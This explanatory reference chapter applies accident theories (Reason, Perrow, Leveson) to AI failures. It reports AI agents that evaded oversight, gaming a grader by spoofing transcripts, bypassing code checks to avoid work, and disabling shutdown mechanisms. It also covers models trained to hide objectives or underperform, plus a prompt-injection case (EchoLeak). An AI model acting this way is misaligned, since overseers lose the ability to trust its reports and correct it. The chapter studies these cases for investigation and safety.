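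The same records don't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely. Actual harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8 per cent of those about assistants. This difference seems to support Perrow's worry about systems that act without waiting for anyone, but most of the assistant records were reports of weaknesses. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 45 and 42 per cent. The adjustment relies on very few records in some groups, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either.

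Only 92 of the 487 records describe failures with no attacker, and these are the closest to accidents in Reason's or Perrow's sense. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. Their employer sells security products for agents, which might have affected what they collected. But they disclose this, and their warning makes it harder to use the registry for the most obvious sales pitch, that agents fail often.

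Near misses are mostly absent from the records. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has happened, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting near misses in AI. These missing cases would let investigators compare accidents with cases where the same weaknesses didn't lead to one, a comparison Perrow accused them of neglecting. Operators also miss some events. Automatic monitors caught 115 of Microsoft's 156 incidents before customers reported them, and Sidhu and colleagues cite another study of AI cloud services in which people had to report 38 per cent of incidents.

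Nobody knows the exposure either, meaning how many systems were running and for how long. Suppose a database contained ten system accidents involving agents and ten involving loan models. If companies ran a thousand times as many loan models, agents would be far more prone to such accidents, but the database would show the same count for both. Perrow's theory is about which systems are prone to which accidents, so testing it requires accident rates.

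What counts as one incident is also unsettled. The registry gives a campaign of attacks one record, however many victims it had. By that rule, Robodebt, with more than 400,000 debtors, would count the same as Tay. Anthropic's three incidents could reasonably count as one, because they all depended on the same open connection.

Finally, the labels would have to be reliable. For the registry, a second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't report an agreement score. Even modest error rates can badly distort the count when one kind of accident is rare. If 10 of every 100 incidents are system accidents and coders get one in ten of each kind wrong, they will correctly label nine system accidents but also mislabel nine latent-condition accidents as system accidents. They will report 18 system accidents instead of 10, and half of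 those 18 will be mislabelled.

### The data that would settle it

About 140 randomly sampled and accurately labelled incidents would be enough to estimate a share of around 10 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, so the number of incidents is not the main obstacle. Microsoft's 156 incidents would be enough for its own service if its files contained the information needed to answer the five questions.

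For each incident, investigators would need to list every contributing factor and say whether the harm would have happened without it. The three-updates case would then have three necessary factors, and in the ignored-warning case they would be the faulty data and the decayed defences. Where possible, engineers should check these judgments by reproducing the failure and removing one factor at a time, as xAI did when it tested Grok's instructions.

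Answering the questions about decisions and warnings requires dated records from before the event. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of changes to a system's design, its documented safeguards, the risks that staff assumed, and how decisions were approved or escalated. Each field should also allow "not investigated" as an answer.

The sample should come from an operator's full log, including near misses and outages that ended without any action. Researchers should also record the number of systems in use and the hours they ran. Two people should then apply the test independently, ideally without knowing how much harm each incident did, because a serious outcome encourages hindsight bias.

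Much of this information already exists inside companies. Ranganathan and colleagues could consult post-mortems and engineers, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from releasing the raw data. OpenAI decided to let outside researchers read its agents' transcripts, and a company could similarly give independent coders access to a random sample of its incident files. To keep the files confidential, it could publish only the verdicts and how often the coders disagreed.

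## Tracing a failure to its cause inside a trained model

Complete incident files would show who approved a model and what they knew, but might not show why the model misbehaved. Many training histories can produce the same behaviour. A loan model that refuses too many farm workers might have learned to do so from faulty income data, from the prejudices of past loan officers, or from a chance link between certain postcodes and missed repayments. The refusals would look the same in all three cases, so an investigator couldn't use them to tell which upstream decision to look for, or whether there was one.

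### Equal test scores, different models

The same training procedure can also produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. The models may differ only because of the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as a model's starting parameters.

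In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs the copies performed almost equally well, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5 per cent right, and a copy two below it about 15 per cent. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. The seed mattered less when the researchers altered the brightness instead, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

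D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures in which a model learns a misleading pattern from its training data. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Copies of that model trained on the same data should all learn to use the ink, because it is a good predictor of cancer in that data.

An investigator could retrain a faulty model with several random seeds. If every copy has the fault, the likely cause is a decision about the data or the training method. If only some do, the data and training method allowed the fault but didn't make it inevitable, and it is more useful to ask whether anyone tested the released copy in the conditions it would be used in.

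Models with equal scores can also differ by design. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trains two models that perform almost identically on harmless data, although only one has learned a hidden harmful behaviour. The other team has to work out which.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made them misbehave on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The effect is called emergent misalignment.

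*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty that they had found in the original model. Its honesty score rose above the original level, but 21 to 24 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. Dishonesty was apparently only part of what had changed. The adjustment reduced the misalignment but did not reveal which training examples had caused it.

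If the broad misbehaviour were as arbitrary as the differences between the 50 image classifiers, some training runs should teach the narrow task equally well without it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such runs by varying the learning schedule and found no strong example. It also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, when it had only read the evaluation questions, helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. These results suggest that the effect is less arbitrary than underspecification alone would imply, although the search for such runs covered only one fine-tuning task.

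Whether such an effect counts as a latent condition depends on how easily someone could have found it. Suppose a bank fine-tuned a chatbot on risky investment advice in 2024, tested it only on financial questions and released it. The chatbot then gave a customer dangerous medical advice. The choice of training data was a specific decision, but nobody had warned that it could affect medical answers. If 40.7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were bad, a tester who asked ten such questions would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer (1 − 0.593¹⁰). This would be a latent-condition accident, even though nobody could have predicted the mechanism, because the harm came from ordinary use and a very small test would almost certainly have exposed the weakness.

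Classifying a failure as a latent-condition accident is harder to defend if only one answer in 100,000 is bad. The failure still meets the criterion, because one faulty model is enough to cause harm in ordinary use. But nobody would have had a warning, and no affordable testing would have found the fault. Perrow's category of system accidents doesn't fit either, because the harm didn't come from a combination of failures.

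### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can study the search for causes by planting one themselves. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four teams of people investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 in three stages:

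1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of this stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks.
3. They trained it to resist questions about its objective.

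Before the third stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, it almost never succeeded in 100 attempts, even when the researchers told the interrogator what the objective was.

Two less direct methods also failed: having the model write the user's side of a conversation, and having it complete a third-person passage about "the assistant". In the original study, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the same objective in their model but used a different training method, so an auditing technique that works on one model may fail on another.

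The researchers had more success looking inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the invented documents. But in the unaltered model, it responded mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers also already knew what they had planted, and hindsight can make a clue inside a model look clearer than it was, as it can with an old memo. They weren't sure that finding the feature would have led an auditing team to the objective.

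Other experiments show that the success of an audit depends heavily on whether the model conceals its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and correctly cleared two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on harder cases.

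Britain's AI Security Institute ran a game about models that deliberately underperform, and found no reliable way to detect them. Further training on the real task removed the underperformance, but outside testers don't always have the access it requires. Like the honesty adjustment, further training can correct a fault that nobody has diagnosed.

These games are easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the organisers know there is a cause to find. A real failure may have several causes, or none that anyone would recognise as a decision. The games also suggest why access to training data matters so much. The documents that Sheshadri and colleagues planted describe the biases openly, so searching the training data might have revealed them in an afternoon, even though 100 interrogations did not.

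### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A model's explanation of its behaviour is also a product of training, so training can change the explanation without changing the behaviour. Before the third stage of training, Sheshadri and colleagues' model correctly gave a bias in reward models as the reason it put odds beside percentages. Afterwards, the reason it gave was that it found the format helpful.

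Even the correct answer was less impressive than it looked, because the invented documents had described the biases and mentioned the Oxford study that the model cited. An agent in a real incident has usually seen no such description of its own flaws. Replit's agent had no comparable source when it wrote that it had "panicked".

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is more useful, because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cautions that this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. It also cites evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

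Outside observers can misread a model too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, lists ten alarming behaviours that had more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, which looked like deception, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the claims as an attack, and traced its response to a sensible safety measure, which was training it to ignore such attacks.

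The essay also shows how to test an explanation. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and commit a small file. Existing errors in the code blocked the commit, and in 13 per cent of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. In its written reasoning, it complained about the amount of work. It bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if the work was the real reason. It also never advised other people not to fix the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work. They found no sign that it tried to hide this, but acknowledged that their test could have missed concealment.

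### What a real investigation needs

On 28 July 2026 METR proposed outside investigations of agents that act against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would also retrain a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

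Underspecification makes the retraining harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training procedure produces a fault in 60 per cent of runs. An investigator who removes an irrelevant dataset and retrains once has a 40 per cent chance of getting a fault-free model and so blaming the wrong dataset. Five fault-free runs in a row would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵). But testing each of 20 datasets this way would take 100 runs, and testing every pair would take another 950. Most investigators could not afford that for a large model, so they would probably repeat only the last stage of training or work with a smaller model.

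Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors are choices made in development, such as the training data and the system prompt. Contextual factors are conditions at the time of the incident, such as the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent reads. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though they use the term without claiming that agents think like people. In Reason's terms, system factors are closest to latent conditions, and cognitive errors are closest to active failures.

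The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The software's failure to filter out the instructions was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. But public information doesn't show whether Copilot misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to determine which error occurred, and the two might need different fixes.

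Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three kinds of record for investigators:

- logs of everything that went into and came out of the agent
- documentation of the system, including a log of changes to each version, and a way to run the same version again
- details of the tools the agent used and what state they were in.

These are mainly technical records. An investigator would also need approvals and internal messages to answer the decision and warning questions.

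Developers keep logs for a limited time. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy breach. If a fault took three months to notice, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations did, the earliest logs would be gone under the 30-day default. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that replaying an incident requires copies of the agent's files and messages, and that these may not be enough if the agent had used live outside services.

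### What the METR and Redwood researchers could examine

The investigation of OpenAI's agents fell well short of METR's proposal:

| METR's proposal | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, but not the research model that ran the rest |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
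| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Nothing; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data | Nothing |

OpenAI was more open than this list suggests. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, then twice invited the researchers back and supplied most of the rest after they pointed out gaps. But Wijk and colleagues, unlike the NTSB, had no power to demand anything. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, although they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions. According to Redwood Research, checking the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside their remit.

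Some of the records were false. Agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, in an attempt to deceive the grader. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery might have escaped notice. In October METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The NTSB received an inaccurate statement from a vehicle operator, but the car it investigated could not alter its own recorder.

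The surviving messages are good evidence of how agents shared work and joined the attack, but they can't show whether a different training method would have prevented the attack. Without the research model, nobody can check whether it would behave the same way again.

### Epistemic accidents

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, proposed the category of epistemic accidents, which might cover the bank's one-in-100,000 fault. An epistemic accident follows from an engineering belief that was reasonable but mistaken. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage in flight in 1988. Downer rejects the usual assumption that a technological failure reveals an error someone could have foreseen. *737-Cabriolet*, an article on the same accident, bases the category on doubts about whether engineers can ever know a technology completely. Downer's *Rational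 Accidents* extends the argument to reactors and other dangerous technologies, where even rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors because tests and models have limits.

One false belief is enough to cause an epistemic accident, so it can happen in a simple system without several failures interacting. Nobody has to have ignored a warning or accepted an obvious danger. Downer doesn't apply the idea to every surprising failure. After a section of fuselage blew out of another Boeing airliner, he wrote that early reports pointed to a "shockingly mundane" immediate cause.

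There is a good case for applying the category to trained models. Developers have often treated models with equal test scores as equivalent, and it was reasonable to expect that training on a narrow task would have mostly narrow effects. Experiments have shown that both beliefs can be wrong. If an accident had been the first evidence against either belief, it would have been unfair to blame the developer for a bad decision and pointless to look for an interaction among several failures.

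The main argument against the category is that AI developers know how little they understand. Aircraft engineers may have had good evidence for a belief that turned out to be false. A developer who admits that nobody can predict a model's behaviour and releases the model anyway has made an upstream decision to accept a known uncertainty, rather than relying on a mistaken belief. The category would also suit companies that want to call a failure unforeseeable, much as Perrow expected owners to call an accident unique.

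Failing to foresee a problem is also harder to excuse once the problem is known. A developer might reasonably have overlooked emergent misalignment in 2024, but has had much less reason to do so since Betley and colleagues published their results. OpenAI might once have believed that agents on separate virtual computers would work separately, but not after its staff saw them communicating in May 2026.

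The category is still worth keeping for a narrow group of cases. An analyst should be able to name the mistaken belief, show that competent engineers held it before the accident and had evidence for it, and explain why no practical test would have exposed it. The bank with the one-in-100,000 fault might qualify, but not the bank that could have found its fault with ten questions.

### Separating the mechanism from the decision to deploy

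An investigator can judge whether someone should have released a model without knowing why it misbehaved. Suppose the lender replaces its loan model with a large neural network, and a test shows that the network refuses nurses three times as often as other applicants with the same finances. Nobody can explain why, but the head of lending reads the result and approves the launch. An investigator could establish this from the test report and the approval email, and classify the refusals as a latent-condition accident without examining the network's parameters.

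In several real cases, people's decisions are known even though the software's behavior hasn't been fully explained. The NTSB never explained why Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but it could document the decision to remove the second operator. Outsiders can't say how training made OpenAI's agents persistent, but they know that OpenAI restarted the evaluations despite clear signs of trouble. Even a perfect account of a model's internal workings wouldn't show who approved the model or what that person knew.

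The decision isn't always clear either. In the Cruise and MiDAS cases, outsiders don't know whether anyone had given a warning. A court or public inquiry can often obtain the missing human records, but it can't obtain an explanation that the developer doesn't have.

The mechanism still matters for choosing a remedy. If an agent deleted important files because it was confused, a filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough. If the agent was deliberately evading oversight, it might find a way around the filter. Identifying the mechanism can also change the classification from a latent-condition accident to a mixed case, as it might for the GPT-4o update.

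An email approving a release can survive for years, but an interaction among training examples leaves only changed parameters that nobody can interpret. Investigators therefore tend to classify failures as latent-condition accidents, in Reason's sense, rather than as system accidents.

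## The systems-theoretic critique of both accounts

Some safety engineers think investigators shouldn't have to choose between Reason and Perrow. The best known is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argues that safety is a property of a whole system. In her view, an accident happens when the system's controls don't keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works.

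The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent and produced a false signal. The software's engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had allowed for their effect on each other. The lender's three updates went wrong in the same way.

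### Constraints, control and feedback

Leveson's model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that keeps the system out of dangerous states. For example, the lander's engines had to stay on until the lander reached the surface.

A control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforces the constraints. It can run from legislators and regulators through managers to operators and software, and each level limits what the level below can do. Control includes rules, training and shared values as well as direct orders. Feedback is the information each level uses to check whether its constraints are holding.

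A process model is a human or software controller's picture of the system it controls, including the system's current state and how that state can change. Accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. In Anthropic's evaluations, the staff believed that the internet connection was closed and had told the Claude models so.

Lost feedback can leave a process model wrong for a long time. Ontario's government eliminated a water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it didn't have to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries. Contaminated water in Walkerton later made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Dulac and colleagues use the case to show how a health minister who receives no reports of a problem can believe the water is safer than it is.

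### A control loop in the Dutch benefits office

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. He applies them briefly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, focusing on the software that scored applications for risk. But the all-or-nothing rule caused much of the harm without that software, so it makes more sense to treat the benefits office as the controller. The process it controlled was the payment and recovery of benefits, including the effect on families.

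A reasonable safety constraint would have been that the office must never reclaim much more than it had overpaid. For the parent who received €10,000 and left €200 of her contribution unpaid, the loop runs as follows:

1. The office observes that €200 is missing.
2. Its process model treats a parent who hasn't paid her full share as having no right to any of the benefit.
3. It acts on that model by reclaiming all €10,000.
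4. The parent falls into debt and objects.
5. Her objection should correct the office's process model, but the office takes earlier court rulings as confirmation that it is right, and treats the next parent the same way.

Ministers and judges could have imposed the constraint from above, but for years they did not. Feedback was also poor, since nobody told the junior minister about the 2017 memo.

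A latent-condition analysis would focus on the office's 2009 choice of the all-or-nothing approach. The control analysis uses the same facts but also covers why years of complaints did not correct that choice. This suggests a different remedy, such as giving the ombudsman the power to suspend a recovery while someone reviews the case.

### The objection to chains of events

Dulac and colleagues object to explaining an accident as a chain of failures, each leading to the next. This explanation suggests preventing accidents by breaking the chain with more reliable parts, backups or barriers, but an extra barrier only makes the chain longer by adding the barrier's own failure. They think nearly all safety research assumes that accidents are chains of failures. Reason's account is open to the objection because it explains accidents by the failure of successive defences.

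The Zeebrugge ferry accident shows that the two approaches differ less in practice than the criticism suggests. Dulac and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and timetables didn't know how their decisions would affect one another. Each decision could have been reasonable on its own. Rasmussen gives more attention to these interactions than Reason does, but Reason had also looked well beyond the crew.

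A stronger objection is that Reason's model is static. Safeguard's *Pure reason* says the Swiss cheese model explained little about how latent failures build up, although Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the slices. The test in this reference has a similar weakness when defences erode through many small, approved decisions. A control analysis handles these cases better because it can examine who should have noticed the drift and what information they lacked.

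### The objection to Perrow's pessimism

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory for using narrow definitions and ambiguous concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, so it can be reliable and still unsafe, as the Mars lander's software was. An operator who breaks a dangerous procedure to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe. The charge of confusing the two applies mainly to high reliability theory, though Leveson and colleagues say that even Perrow seems to assume that accidents require parts to fail.

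Dulac and colleagues also argue that Perrow gave up on engineering too soon. He argued that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues find his argument compelling for redundancy (backup parts and duplicate checks) but say he considered no other engineering solution. Designers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary connections or use plugs that fit only the correct socket. They don't have to predict every accident, since lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

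This is partly unfair to Perrow, who recommended modular designs and looser coupling. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that his two factors suggest how to design safer systems, and one of their examples could also support him. They attribute the safety of American air traffic control to loose coupling, because the system divides the airspace into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

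The remaining disagreement is about how often a simpler design can do the same job. Dulac and colleagues say it usually can, but they don't count cases. Replit's separate databases are a simple fix that removes a dangerous connection, but the entangled inputs of a trained model are much harder to separate.

### The critique applied to AI

Dobbe thinks AI safety research has concentrated too much on the model and too little on how people use it. His examples include a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. He derives two possible constraints from the NTSB's findings. The car could prevent drivers from disengaging from driving for long periods, and Tesla could limit Autopilot to situations where its vision errors can't become dangerous. Neither constraint requires knowing why the vision system missed the lorry, which makes this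 approach attractive for opaque models.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that benchmark scores measure a component, not the safety of the system around it. It describes a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure concealed it.

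Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They list Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger, and say people knew the risks beforehand but social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. This is weak evidence against Perrow, who eventually counted only Three Mile Island of these five as a system accident.

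Their paper also cites with approval Perrow's view that failure is one of a system's normal behaviours. They add that designers who had foreseen such a failure would probably have changed the design. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the hazards were well known, unless the people who knew about them were unable to act. Kelley, the engineer whose memo stalled before Three Mile Island, was in that position.

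### Did Reason assume that holes are random?

Kroll and colleagues call the Swiss cheese model an older model "in which failure is assumed to be random". The drawing may give that impression, but in Reason's account one latent condition can open holes in several slices, so the holes can have a common cause.

The difference affects risk estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that four defences each fail independently on one day in ten. All four will then fail together on one day in 10,000 (0.1⁴). If a staff shortage also disables all four on one day in 100, they will fail together about 100 times as often. An analyst who multiplies the four probabilities will miss this, but Reason's account directs attention to the staff shortage.

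*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) examines the criticisms of Reason's model and concludes that it remains relevant because of its systemic foundations and its long use in high-risk industries. Long use is weak evidence of accuracy, since a simple drawing can stay in use because it is easy to teach. The case for its systemic foundations is better. According to the paper's abstract, Reason developed the model over ten years, after debates in which the ideas of Rasmussen and Perrow were circulating.

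Provan and Rae, safety researchers at Griffith University, were less sympathetic when they discussed the article on their podcast. They raised the criticism that the model offers little guidance, and one of them said the worst excuse an academic can give is that a model was never meant to be scientific. Investigators need a procedure as well as a picture, and later researchers have tried to supply that procedure.

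### Eight analyses of the Tempe crash

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applies eight methods to the Tempe crash, including HFACS, which is based on Reason's model, and STAMP-CAST, which is based on Leveson's.

| Method | Approach | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | Works back from the crash to the causes it needed | An unsafe crossing point, disabled automatic braking and a late reaction by the operator, with reasons for each |
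| Bow-tie | Sets threats and defences before a hazard, and consequences after it | Six threats, with no working defence against any of them |
| STEP | Plots each participant's actions on a timeline | The order of events, with little about management |
| HFACS | Sorts failures into four levels, from unsafe acts to the organisation | An overloaded operator and Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour, but nothing about government |
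| FRAM | Examines how variations in ordinary functions combine | Seven of 13 functions didn't work as safe operation required |
| EAST | Maps networks of tasks, information and participants | Problems at 9 of 16 points in the task network, 8 of 26 in the information network and 5 of 19 in the social network |
| AcciMap | Links decisions from equipment up to government and international bodies | 39 decisions, actions and events, with 19 participants who might have influenced them |
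| STAMP-CAST | Looks for inadequate control and feedback at each level | Failures at every level, including missing standards and regulations |

The methods differed mainly in how many levels of the system they covered. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level, from the equipment to government policy. The eight analyses don't contradict one another about what happened. None was meant to establish whether anyone had given a warning or whether the interaction was unforeseen, so they can't show whether Tempe was a latent-condition accident or a system accident.

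The available evidence limited all eight analyses, and a better method could not have made up for the missing information. Stanton and colleagues had only the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, because the final report hadn't appeared. Every analysis includes Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking, but none mentions the lost tracking history or the one-second braking delay. The STAMP-CAST analysis found that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback, but the NTSB later established that supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators, a serious failure of feedback.

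Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, but they rated the methods themselves and took some of their criteria from Rasmussen, who created AcciMap. They acknowledged that its good score on those criteria was perhaps unsurprising. They also found that most of the methods had little, if any, evidence of reliability or validity, so it is unclear whether a different team would have produced the same eight analyses. STAMP-CAST has the further drawbacks of requiring time and expertise and assuming a hierarchy that may not exist.

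### A missing constraint is easy to find afterwards

After any accident, an analyst can write a constraint that would have prevented it. For the lender's three updates, the constraint might be that the software must never refuse an applicant whose income it hasn't read. That sounds obvious after the accident, but none of the three teams had a reason to write it down a week before. If analysts can find a missing constraint after every latent-condition accident and every system accident, finding one doesn't help them tell which kind occurred.

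Control analysis therefore has the same hindsight problem as the search for upstream decisions. In an example from Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, or could do so without a backup, and NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers allowing flights despite unresolved problems. An investigator can easily find the waiver that mattered after a disaster, but managers had to decide beforehand which of the 3,000 deserved attention first.

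Leveson's approach has a partial answer, because engineers can use it before an accident. Dulac and Leveson (2004), in *An Approach to Design for Safety in Complex Systems*, demonstrate a hazard analysis that is refined as the system is designed. A dated analysis like this would help someone applying the test. If it had identified the missing constraint and managers had ignored the finding, it would count as a warning. If competent engineers had searched for dangerous interactions and missed the one that occurred, the analysis would be unusually good evidence that nobody had anticipated it.

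The classification is still necessary despite this critique. Under STAMP, both of the lender's accidents would count as inadequate control, but the lender would still need to know that an analyst had predicted one and nobody had predicted the other.

The critique does add a useful sixth question: who was supposed to enforce the relevant constraint, and how would they have known it was failing? The answer shouldn't affect the classification, because the question applies to any accident, but it can improve the remedy. For example, OpenAI needed a better way to pass on what its responders had learned in June, whether the attack on Hugging Face was a latent-condition accident or a mixed case.
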